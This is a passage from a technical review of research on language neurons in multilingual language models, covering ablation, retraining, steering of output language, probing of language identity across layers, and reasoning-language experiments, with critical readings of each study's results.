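| XQuAD, Llama | Hindi | 38 | 40 | 36 | 23 | 37 |
| XQuAD, Llama | Chinese | 56 | 10 | 3 | 33 | 33 |
| XQuAD, Nemo | Vietnamese | 39 | 42 | 40 | 13 | 11 |
| XQuAD, Nemo | Hindi | 38 | 35 | 37 | 22 | 36 |
| XQuAD, Nemo | Chinese | 47 | 24 | 0 | 14 | 24 |

The full results include four more percentiles and a second way of choosing neurons, for a total of 96 XNLI settings. Only 11 of them beat the unmodified model, and the largest gain was 0.6 points. That is about one standard error if the researchers used all of XNLI's roughly 5,000 test questions per language. On XQuAD, the largest gain in exact match was in Chinese, from 56 to 61. The exact-match scores are all whole numbers, so the sample may have been only 100 questions, in which case five points is also about one standard error.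 Many of the losses are far too large to be chance.

Mondal and colleagues designed their second selection method, Activation Probability 90p, to avoid two weaknesses of LAPE, which depends on the choice of languages compared and ignores differences among negative values. The new method ranks neurons by how often their value exceeds a 90th percentile. In the printed formula, that percentile comes from the same neuron's values in the same language, so every neuron would score 10% and no ranking would be possible. The text around the formula mentions the overall distribution of activations, which would work. Even then, the method never compares languages, so a neuron with high values in every language could count as a language neuron for each of them. The neurons it selects barely overlap with LAPE's.

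### What zeroing costs on each test

Mondal and colleagues conclude that zeroing language neurons doesn't significantly degrade task performance. That holds on XNLI, where zeroing LAPE neurons costs 0.9 points on average. On XQuAD it costs 20. Llama's Chinese score falls from 56 to 33, and Nemo's Vietnamese score falls from 39 to 13. (Llama's Chinese scores for zero and for the 10th percentile are identical in both exact match and F1, so one may be a copying error, but the other five scores also fall by at least nine points.)

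Zeroing the neurons from the second method has much less effect. Five of the six XQuAD scores change by a point or less, and the sixth, Hindi in Nemo, drops from 38 to 33. Whether zeroing is nearly harmless therefore depends on both the test and which neurons are zeroed.

The difference between the tests is clearest for the Vietnamese neurons in Nemo, where zeroing them lowers the XNLI score by 1.3 points and the XQuAD score by 26. XNLI requires the model to pick one of three labels, without writing any Vietnamese, while XQuAD requires the exact words of an answer. The location of LAPE neurons suggests they could affect wording. By the researchers' counts for seven languages in Llama, about 60% of them are in the last six of the 32 layers, and other experiments link late layers to the choice of output language.

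Exact match can exaggerate the damage, because it gives no credit for "in 1990" when the right answer is "1990". Holding Nemo's Chinese neurons at their mean cut exact match from 47 to 24 but the more lenient F1 only from 74.9 to 74.0, so its answers still contained most of the right text. Zeroing neurons, however, lowered Nemo's F1 in Vietnamese from 74.6 to 45.0, so it changed more than the form of the answers.

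XQuAD also has longer texts than XNLI, so the extra loss could come from having more to read, but results from the distribution-aware study make this less likely. Replacing the values of LAPE's Japanese neurons in Llama 3.1 8B lowered accuracy far more on MGSM, where the model usually writes out its working, than on Belebele, where it reads a passage and picks an option. In Le and Li's experiment, intervening on LAPE neurons also made almost no difference to MMLU, another multiple-choice test. These neurons most likely matter more for producing text than for choosing between options, though nobody seems to have tested the same passages and questions in both formats.

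### Whether zero switches a neuron off

Mondal and colleagues suggest that the losses may be small because zero is not a true "off" value. They report that performance drops clearly when neurons are set to their 10th percentile, but not when they are set to zero. For LAPE neurons on XQuAD, this pattern holds about half the time. It fails in Hindi, where the models score 23 and 22 with the neurons set to zero, and 37 and 36 with them set to the 10th percentile.

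A low value isn't more "off" than zero in any case. Both models have gated feed-forward blocks, in which a neuron adds

$$\text{SiLU}(g)\,u\,v$$

to the residual stream. Here $g$ is the input to the gate, $u$ is the value that the gate multiplies, and $v$ is the neuron's fixed vector. Holding the gate's output at a constant $c$ changes this to $c\,u\,v$. If $c = 0$, the neuron adds nothing, whatever $u$ is. If $c = -0.2$ and $u = 2$, it adds $-0.4v$, even on tokens where the gate would normally have been almost shut. The 10th percentile therefore leaves many neurons switched on with the wrong sign.

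Mondal and colleagues define a neuron as SiLU's output, which never goes below about −0.28, but they report average activations of about −0.26 in Llama and −0.40 in Nemo. These figures must therefore describe the gate's input, $g$. If the team recorded inputs and then inserted them as outputs, they gave the network values it could never produce itself. For example, the 10th percentile across Nemo's neurons is about −1.0. This might explain why, with the second selection method, using the 10th percentile reduced Nemo's exact match to zero in all three languages. If they inserted the values before SiLU, −1.0 would become a normal output of −0.27.

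Setting a neuron to zero switches it off, but this may still disturb later layers if zero is an unusual value for that neuron. In both models, zero lies between the 75th and 90th percentiles of the recorded activations, so it is higher than most values but not extreme.

### Lost information or a false signal

Mondal and colleagues suggest that overwriting hurts because language neurons are polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to several unrelated things. A "Hindi" neuron might also carry information about whether two sentences contradict each other, and setting the neuron to a fixed value would erase that information. Similarly, Tran and colleagues think language neurons also do some of the reasoning.

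The Hindi results on XNLI fit this explanation poorly. Zeroing Nemo's LAPE neurons removes everything they contribute and lowers the score by 1.2 points. Holding them at their 90th percentile lowers it by 9.2 points, even though $u$ still varies and some information gets through. The larger loss must therefore come mainly from the fixed value itself, which forces the gates open on every token. The second selection method shows the same pattern on Vietnamese XQuAD, where Nemo's score stays at 39 when the neurons are set to zero but falls to 11 when they are set to their mean.

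Polysemantic neurons could still explain the cases where zeroing does serious damage, as with LAPE neurons on XQuAD. But zeroing neurons that only helped the model write Vietnamese would cause the same loss. Mondal and colleagues didn't examine what else the neurons respond to, and they didn't overwrite random neurons for comparison.

Gentler interventions seem to work better. *Language Arithmetics* found that adding to neurons' values controlled the output language of Llama 3.1 8B better than replacing them, probably because it disturbed the model less. *Cross-Lingual Activation Steering for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) blends new values with the existing ones and reports that controlled changes can improve transfer. Mondal and colleagues' negative result would then be due more to overwriting the values than to the neurons themselves. However, *Language Steering for Multilingual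 In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that earlier interventions on language neurons either lowered task accuracy or were not tested for their effect on it.

Changes to units other than neurons can also help a skill cross between languages. *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026) strengthens features that are weaker in a low-resource language than in English. Features are patterns of activity that can span many neurons. This raised the MGSM score of Gemma-2-9B from 75.6% to 81.2% in Bengali and from 74.4% to 75.6% in Telugu, and the model kept answering in the right language. The gains are 14 and 3 problems out of 250, so only the Bengali gain is much larger than noise.

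### Retraining the neurons

Mondal and colleagues also retrained the neurons with LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, a cheap way to fine-tune a model. LoRA leaves the original weight matrix $W$ unchanged and learns a correction to it, which is the product of two much smaller matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ is a $d \times k$ matrix, $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$. A feed-forward matrix in Llama 3.1 8B is 4,096 by 14,336, or about 59 million weights. With $r = 64$, the value used here, $B$ and $A$ together have 1.2 million weights, 2% of that number.

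To restrict the training to language neurons, they multiplied the correction element by element by a mask $M$, which is 1 for weights that belong to those neurons and 0 for all others:

$$W' = W + M \otimes (BA)$$

They then trained the neurons for English, for the test language or for both. As a control, they trained ten random neurons per layer. The table shows Llama's XNLI accuracy in per cent, with neurons chosen by LAPE.

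| Language | Neurons not retrained | English neurons | Test-language neurons | Both | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 80.5 | 80.2 | 80.1 | 80.1 | 80.1 |
| Hindi | 75.0 | 74.9 | 74.9 | 74.9 | 74.8 |
| Urdu | 70.0 | 69.8 | 69.8 | 70.0 | 69.8 |

The differences are negligible, and overwriting the neurons after retraining them didn't help either. But the experiment had little chance of finding a benefit, because in every version Mondal and colleagues also trained the attention layers and the classifier that picks the label. They conclude from the random control that training attention is already enough to learn the task, which leaves little for the neurons to add.

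The training data were also in English, even for the Vietnamese neurons. The training signal for a neuron's output vector is proportional to the neuron's value, so if that value is near zero on English text, training on English changes the vector little. The learning rate for XNLI was one-fiftieth of the rate for XQuAD and may have been too low to change the neurons much. The paper reports retraining results only for XNLI, where removing the neurons made almost no difference.

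### Four hundred documents

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues reported the opposite result in 2024. They fine-tuned only the neurons chosen by PLND, around 0.1% of the parameters, in the base version of Mistral-7B. They trained each copy of the model on next-token prediction, using 400 Wikipedia articles in one language. The table shows average test scores, with random neurons as a control. The English row averages the four models trained on the other languages.

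| Language of the tests | No neurons trained | Random neurons trained | Language neurons trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 41.1 | 40.8 | 44.6 |
| Vietnamese | 32.7 | 32.7 | 34.9 |
| Thai | 25.6 | 25.2 | 28.5 |
| Arabic | 21.7 | 21.2 | 23.4 |
| Swahili | 15.1 | 15.1 | 16.9 |

They describe these as averages over four tests (MGSM, XQuAD, X-CSQA and XLSum). But the standard XQuAD has no Swahili questions and MGSM has no Vietnamese or Arabic ones, so the averages probably cover different tests for different languages. In a separate experiment with German, French, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, average gains ranged from 2.3 points on XLSum to 4.4 on XQuAD. Training on 800 articles worked less well than training on 400, which Zhao, Zhang and colleagues attribute to overfitting to Wikipedia.

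Surprisingly, English gained 3.5 points, more than any of the four languages in the training text. This looks more like evidence against a clear division of neurons between languages, although Zhao, Zhang and colleagues see it as a sign of one. If Swahili neurons served only Swahili, training them on Swahili text should leave English unchanged. PLND's "Swahili" neurons probably include many that English also uses.

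The model also probably learned little English mathematics or common sense from Swahili and Thai articles. It was a base model that hadn't been trained to follow instructions, so a small change to its weights could have made its answers easier to score. In the work of Shomali and colleagues, better formatting had a similar effect on Qwen3-4B's mathematics scores.

The random control shows that not every set of neurons that size produces these gains when trained. But random neurons are usually less active than the ones PLND selects, so they receive a weaker training signal. Training equally active neurons chosen for another language would be a better control.

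The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they trained the neurons for different purposes. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues trained them on more text in the language of the test, so any gain in Swahili could come from knowing Swahili better rather than from a skill transferred from English. Mondal and colleagues trained them on an English task with no text in the test language, so only their experiment measured cross-lingual transfer in the usual sense.

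The neurons also differed, as PLND's include some in attention, while LAPE's are all in the feed-forward blocks. Mondal and colleagues trained attention in every version, so their baseline would already include any benefit from changing it. A fair comparison would train LAPE's and PLND's neurons in the same model on the same Vietnamese text, with everything else frozen, before teaching the model a task in English.

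*Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* (2025) uses LAPE to select the lowest-scoring 5% of neurons, then trains them to adapt a model to 12 languages, including Maltese and Welsh. Tezuka and Inoue think the model reasons in a particular region, and they suggest training transfer neurons to bring low-resource languages closer to it.

### Shared neurons and bridge languages

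Neurons that languages share might help with transfer even if neurons specific to one language don't. In *Linguistic Neuron Overlap Patterns to Facilitate Cross-lingual Transfer on Low-resource Languages*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025) examine this possibility in direct response to Mondal and colleagues. They first observed that LLaMA 3 translated 47.0% of a set of Arabic words correctly into Hebrew, but 64.5% when the prompt had it translate each word into English first.

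Their method, BridgeX-ICL, uses neurons to choose the intermediate language, or bridge. For each language, it collects the neurons that are active most often. It then compares the neurons that the source and target languages share with those belonging only to a candidate bridge, such as English or Spanish. The comparison uses the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, a measure of statistical dependence:

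$$\text{HSIC} = \frac{1}{n^2}\,\text{Tr}(KHLH)$$

$K$ contains the similarity between each pair of $n$ items in one set of activations, $L$ contains the same for the other set, and $H$ subtracts the averages. The score is high when pairs that are similar in one set are also similar in the other. The method picks the candidate with the highest average score over the middle layers and names it in the prompt.

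Across 15 language pairs, the bridges raised word-translation accuracy by an average of 8.5 points in LLaMA 3 and 3.5 in Mistral-7B. On Belebele, where the model first translated the passage into the bridge language, the average gains were 6.0 and 4.5 points, respectively. XNLI results cover only three pairs, all with Swahili as the target. Accuracy there rose by 0.6 to 3.7 points from baselines of about 36%, while random guessing would give 33%.

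Using a bridge language explains these gains better than choosing it by its neurons does. In the 12 word-translation pairs that don't include English, always using English as the bridge gains 8.9 points in LLaMA 3 and 5.0 in Mistral. BridgeX-ICL, which chooses the bridge by its neurons, gains 9.8 and 4.1. Averaged over the two models, it gains no more than always using English.

Xu and colleagues also use the shared neurons only to measure how a model relates its languages, and never alter them to produce the gains. Their results therefore don't show that shared neurons carry a skill from one language to another, and don't contradict Mondal and colleagues.

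### What alignment changes

Multilingual alignment gives better evidence about shared neurons, because it does improve transfer. It trains a model to answer questions in other languages the way it answers them in English. Zhang, Lai and colleagues studied a method called MAPO. The model writes several answers to a question in another language, such as Chinese, and a translation program estimates how likely each answer is as a translation of the model's English one. Training then makes the model favour the answers with higher estimates.

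To see how this changes the neurons, they extended LAPE with a term that favours active neurons:

$$\text{score} = -\sum_k p'_k \ln p'_k - \lambda \max_k p_k$$

Here $p_k$ and $p'_k$ are the activation probabilities before and after normalisation, as in LAPE, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the new term. They took the neurons with the lowest 1% of scores and counted the languages, out of ten, in which each was highly active. Neurons highly active in one language are language-specific, those in two to nine are language-related, and those in all ten are general. The activation data came from mathematics answers instead of Wikipedia.

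Language-related neurons mattered far more than language-specific ones. MistralMathOctopus, a 7-billion-parameter model for mathematics, had an average of 613 specific and 2,006 related neurons for each language other than English. Silencing a language's specific neurons lowered its own MGSM score by an average of 5 points, while silencing the related ones as well lowered it by 29. For Japanese, silencing the specific neurons caused no loss, but silencing both kinds lowered the score by 53 points, almost to zero. Silencing the Japanese neurons also lowered the Thai score by 29 points and the Chinese score by 23. Some of these losses may come from answers given in another language, which the tests counted as wrong.

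After alignment, the model had 486 fewer language-specific neurons, 922 more language-related ones and 971 more general ones. The number of language-related neurons shared by exactly two languages fell by 236, so the overall increase in language-related neurons came entirely from those shared by three or more.

Languages that were not part of the alignment also improved. Zhang, Lai and colleagues aligned only Chinese and German with English, and the average MGSM score over ten languages rose from 57.8% to 63.6%. Chinese and German gained an average of 5.0 points, while the seven other non-English languages gained an average of 6.9, with French rising from 56.8% to 69.2% and Russian from 59.2% to 71.2%. Aligning only Swahili and Thai raised the overall average to 64.7%.

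In the Chinese and German experiment, neuron counts changed by similar amounts in the aligned languages and the others. The aligned languages lost an average of 37 language-specific neurons and gained 232 language-related ones, while the others lost 36 and gained 205. Zhang, Lai and colleagues hypothesise that the newly shared neurons help the languages left out of the alignment.

That would explain the pattern, but the researchers didn't silence the newly shared neurons to see whether the gains disappeared. Alignment also makes a model's answers in different languages more like translations of each other. If the researchers measured activations on each model's own answers, that similarity could raise the counts of shared neurons even if the model solved problems the same way as before.

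*Cross-Lingual Activation Steering for Multilingual Language Models* even reports that good transfer depends on keeping each language's internal states in a separate cluster. Both findings could be true, because a few directions in a model's internal state can separate the languages while most of its neurons serve several languages.

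## Whether language identity sits in a removable part of the model

Attempts to remove a language from a model assume that the model handles that language in a limited part of the network. But Martins and Dunn reported in October 2026 that a simple classifier can identify a sentence's language from every layer of Llama 3.2 1B. Other researchers have changed a model's output language by altering a small share of its neurons. These results are compatible because information about language can be present throughout a network even if only a few parts use it to set the output language.

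### Language in every layer

Martins and Dunn used 400,000 sentences from the European Parliament, each in Portuguese, Spanish and French. At each of the model's 16 layers, they averaged each sentence's token vectors, then averaged these sentence averages for each language to get its centroid. In layers 1, 8 and 16, between 98% and 99% of the sentences in each language were closest to their own language's centroid. Transcripts of TED talks gave similar results.

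They conclude that language, more than content, organises the model's internal states at every layer. But averaging so many sentences removes their content from the centroids, so this test only compares one language with another, and a small, consistent difference is enough to pass it. Suppose sentences vary equally along all 2,048 dimensions of the state, and two languages differ along just one. For 99% of sentences to fall on the right side of the midpoint, the centroids must be about 4.7 standard deviations apart. The difference between the languages would still account for only about 0.3% of the total variation:

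$$\frac{2.33^2}{2048 + 2.33^2} \approx 0.003$$

How well the centroids generalized to a separate set of about 70 short, clearly Portuguese texts also depended on the layer. In layer 8, all the texts lay nearest the Portuguese centroid, but in layer 16, 97% lay nearest the French one.

Martins and Dunn gave the classifier a harder task. They used 5,000 sentences in each of about 200 languages, keeping a fifth for testing and training it on the rest. The table shows F-scores, which combine the share of a language's sentences that the classifier identifies with how often it is right when it names that language. A perfect score is 1, and guessing would score about 0.005. The average in the layers not shown is also between 0.88 and 0.90.

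| Layer | Average, all languages | Spanish | English | Hindi | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.99 |
| 6 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| 8 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.99 |
| 12 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| 14 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 1.00 |

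The average is highest in the first layer, where the model has done the least processing, so much of the information probably comes straight from the characters and words. Thai, the only language in the data written in the Thai script, scores almost perfectly. Hindi shares its script with several other languages and has the lowest score of the eight languages that the model officially supports. But the score for Spanish improves after the first layer, so the model's processing does make some languages easier to tell apart.

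### Why the middle layers have to carry it

Each layer of a transformer receives its input only from the previous layer. If the late layers turn an answer into Thai because the question was in Thai, information about the question's language must have passed through the middle layers. This also holds for attention, since a late layer attends to vectors that have passed through the middle layers too. The three-stage account therefore predicts that language is readable at every layer, even if the middle layers don't use it.

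The result rules out the strongest claim about language-neutral middle layers, that the model has discarded the question's language by the time it reaches them. Martins and Dunn accept that the same layers could also contain concepts that don't depend on language.

Another of their experiments shows that the signal depends partly on earlier text, not only on a sentence's own words. They collected 70 sentences that could be either Portuguese or Spanish, such as "Este documento será publicado esta semana" ("This document will be published this week"). They put a clearly Portuguese, Spanish or French sentence before each one and measured the vectors for the ambiguous sentence alone. Its words were the same each time, so any change in the vectors had to come from attention to the earlier sentence.

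The earlier sentence moved the ambiguous one towards its own language, and did so more in the middle layers than in the first and last. The middle layers therefore carry information about the language of the surrounding text, but this doesn't show that a model needs that information to add two numbers or recall a capital city.

### Switching the output language

*Language Arithmetics*, by contrast, tested the effect of changing the neurons. The team asked the base version of Llama 3.1 8B six simple questions, such as where it was from, in 21 languages. To get a Japanese answer to a French question, for example, they silenced the French LAPE neurons and boosted the Japanese ones. A language-identification program checked the language of each answer. The table shows the percentage of answers in the intended language, using the 1% or 5% of neurons with the lowest LAPE scores.

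| Change to the target language's neurons | Target only, 1% | Target only, 5% | Question's language also silenced, 1% | Question's language also silenced, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add their average value for that language | 30.5 | 43.3 | 42.3 | 55.4 |
| Add the difference from their average for other languages | 28.5 | 37.5 | 40.5 | 51.2 |
| Replace their value with the average for that language | 23.1 | 32.8 | 35.7 | 42.8 |

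The best method worked a little over half the time. The 5% set contains at most about 23,000 neurons for all 21 languages, so each switch altered only part of it. The model was easier to force into languages with plenty of training data, such as Chinese, Japanese and German, than into those with little.

These success rates measure only the language of the answer, so a nonsensical answer in Japanese would count as a success. *Language Arithmetics* acknowledges that the quality of the forced answers needs more rigorous testing. The questions also required almost no knowledge or reasoning. In separate tests of translation, question answering and reading, boosting a language's neurons mostly had a neutral or modestly positive effect, but those tests didn't involve silencing another language.

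The team also silenced the neurons of widely used languages one after another while asking 70 questions in English. Without its English neurons, the model mostly answered in Spanish or French. With the French neurons silenced too, it mostly switched to Russian. Some answers were still in English. Languages therefore seem to compete within the model, and the LAPE neurons only partly determine which one it answers in.

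### A hundred neurons that cause English answers

In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025) changed far fewer neurons in Llama 3 8B, which often answers in English when the question is in another language. In one experiment, they replaced only the first token in the wrong language with the token that a version of the model with extra multilingual training would have written, then let the original model continue. Across 15 languages, the share of lines in the right language rose from 39.9% to 73.3%, so the model could often write in the right language once it had started.

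To find the neurons responsible, they measured how much each one raised the probability of the wrong token $w$:

$$\text{Imp}(v) = \log p(w \mid v + A + h) - \log p(w \mid A + h)$$

Here $v$ is the neuron's contribution to the residual stream, $h$ is the layer's input and $A$ is the output of the layer's attention. If adding the neuron raises the probability of an English word from 0.2 to 0.3, its score is ln 1.5, or 0.41. The highest-scoring neurons were mostly in the last layers. For each language, the researchers chose the 100 neurons whose scores fell most in the version with multilingual training, about 0.02% of the neurons in the feed-forward blocks, and set them to zero while the original model generated text.

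Silencing the chosen neurons raised the average share of lines in the right language from 35.7% to 77.8% across 14 languages other than English. Chinese rose from 24.0% to 89.4%, but Korean only from 23.5% to 40.3%. Silencing the 100 neurons that most often ranked as important had no effect on the average, so the gain doesn't come from silencing any influential neurons at random. The chosen neurons push the model away from Chinese, so they aren't "Chinese neurons" in the usual sense.

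In the preprint, Nie and colleagues claimed that the edit reduces wrong-language answers "without harming general competence", but in the published abstract they write "largely preserving". The preprint's scores support the weaker wording. Average accuracy fell from 46.4% to 44.9% on XNLI and from 98.4% to 98.2% on classifying product reviews as positive or negative. Some XNLI scores changed much more than the average, as shown here in per cent.

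| Language | XNLI, intact | XNLI, edited |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 42 | 37 |
| German | 54 | 54 |
| Spanish | 46 | 50 |
| French | 49 | 50 |
| Hindi | 47 | 48 |
| Russian | 37 | 30 |
| Turkish | 46 | 52 |
| Vietnamese | 46 | 37 |
| Chinese | 51 | 46 |

Guessing would score 33%, so Vietnamese lost about two-thirds of its margin over chance and Russian ended up below chance. If Nie and colleagues used all of XNLI's roughly 5,000 questions per language, these changes are far too large to be luck. If they used 100 per language, the drop in the Vietnamese score is only about 1.3 standard errors.

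In both tests, the model only has to pick a label. Mondal and colleagues' results suggest that such tests can miss damage to written answers, so these two are weak evidence of general competence. Nie and colleagues also report that perplexity improved from 25.8 to 21.8, which they take as a sign of fluent writing. But many of the original answers were in English and most of the edited ones weren't, so the difference between the figures may partly reflect the change of language.

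### Making a model think in the user's language

Reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, provide a different kind of evidence. Qi and colleagues told such models which language to think in, then enforced the instruction by starting the thinking with a sentence in that language. The table shows results, in per cent, for two 32-billion-parameter models before and after that sentence was added. AIME is a mathematics competition for strong secondary-school students, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions. The averages appear to cover every pairing of 11 question languages with 11 thinking languages.

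| Model | Test | Thinking in the requested language | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-32B | AIME | 46.3 → 97.9 | 25.5 → 17.0 |
| R1-Distill-32B | GPQA | 42.3 → 96.6 | 40.3 → 33.4 |
| R1-Distill-32B | MGSM | 94.0 → 98.8 | 70.2 → 71.7 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | AIME | 32.9 → 95.8 | 44.8 → 29.6 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | GPQA | 32.8 → 94.7 | 53.6 → 39.8 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | MGSM | 83.1 → 98.6 | 75.4 → 71.9 |

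Qi and colleagues conclude that making a model think in the requested language reduces accuracy more on harder problems. But the models already thought in that language on most problems in MGSM, the easier benchmark, so the opening sentence had much less to change there. For each point that language matching rose, the Skywork model lost about 0.24 points of accuracy on AIME and 0.23 on MGSM. In that model, at least, switching language may reduce accuracy about equally on easy and hard problems.

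If reasoning is entangled with language, changing the language a model thinks in could disrupt its reasoning. But the models may also just have had too little practice reasoning in most languages. When Qi and colleagues asked R1-Distill-32B to think in French without the opening sentence, it nearly always thought in English. When they asked for Japanese, it usually thought in Chinese. English and Chinese are the most common languages in its training data, and it performed best in them.

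*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) adds support for the uneven-training explanation. It gave a model thinking that the model had written in Swahili or Telugu, to use on questions in other languages. Accuracy was usually higher when the thinking was first translated into English, although the steps were meant to stay the same. The paper suggests that English-heavy training is partly responsible. Translation may also have helped for a different reason, by tidying up badly written Swahili.

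Qi and colleagues tried to reduce the loss of accuracy by further training the 7-billion-parameter R1 model on 100 or 250 worked solutions in Japanese, Thai or Telugu. The model then reasoned in Thai and Telugu almost every time, but remained less accurate than the original. This is only weak evidence against uneven training as the cause of the loss, because a few hundred examples can't make up for a shortage of reasoning text in a language.

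The two explanations can both be true. A model that learned to reason almost entirely from English text might develop reasoning that works best on English text, which would be entanglement caused by uneven training. A fair test would be to train models on equal amounts of reasoning in several languages and check whether any performance loss remained. Even then, the result would be weak evidence about whether a researcher can remove Thai, because forcing a model to think in Thai adds a requirement, whereas ablation removes part of the model.

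### What would count as detachable

To test whether language identity can be removed without harming other abilities, researchers need to remove the language neurons, then check whether a newly trained classifier can still identify the language from the model's activations and whether the model can still do the task. The task score should count correct answers in any language.

| Language information after the cut | Task scores | What it would show | Closest evidence |
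|---|---|---|---|
| No longer readable | Steady | Language identity is detachable | None that is complete |
| No longer readable | Fall | The model needs it, or the cut did other damage | None for languages |
| Readable in the middle layers, but the model answers in another language | Steady | Control of the output language is detachable | French and German experts in Qwen3 |
| Still readable, with the output language unchanged | Steady | Little, because the cut may have missed | Some LAPE ablations |

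The third row has the best support. When Chen, Cai and colleagues blocked late experts in Qwen3, the model mostly stopped answering in French or German but solved as many problems as before. They left the middle layers untouched, so the question's language was still available there. Nie and colleagues silenced a hundred neurons, but their result supports this row less strongly because they didn't test reasoning or recall with the edit in place.

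Zhao, Guo and colleagues came closest to the case in the first row, since language fidelity fell as they removed more of the language subspace. But they only weakened the signal, and they didn't retrain a classifier to see what was left. Armstrong and colleagues found the second row's pattern for academic subjects, which could be decoded but not detached. Nobody has shown this for languages.

One way to test the first row would be to take the language component out before the middle layers and put it back afterwards. If $P$ is the projection onto the language subspace and $f$ stands for the middle layers,

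$$h_{\text{out}} = f(h - Ph) + Ph$$

The late layers would then still receive the signal they need to answer in Thai. A researcher would have to check whether a classifier could still identify the language from the middle layers and, if so, repeat the subtraction at each layer. The control would be to remove directions that vary as much but are unrelated to language. The middle layers would need information about the question's language if the model's scores fell much further than in the control, but not if it still solved Thai problems and answered in Thai.
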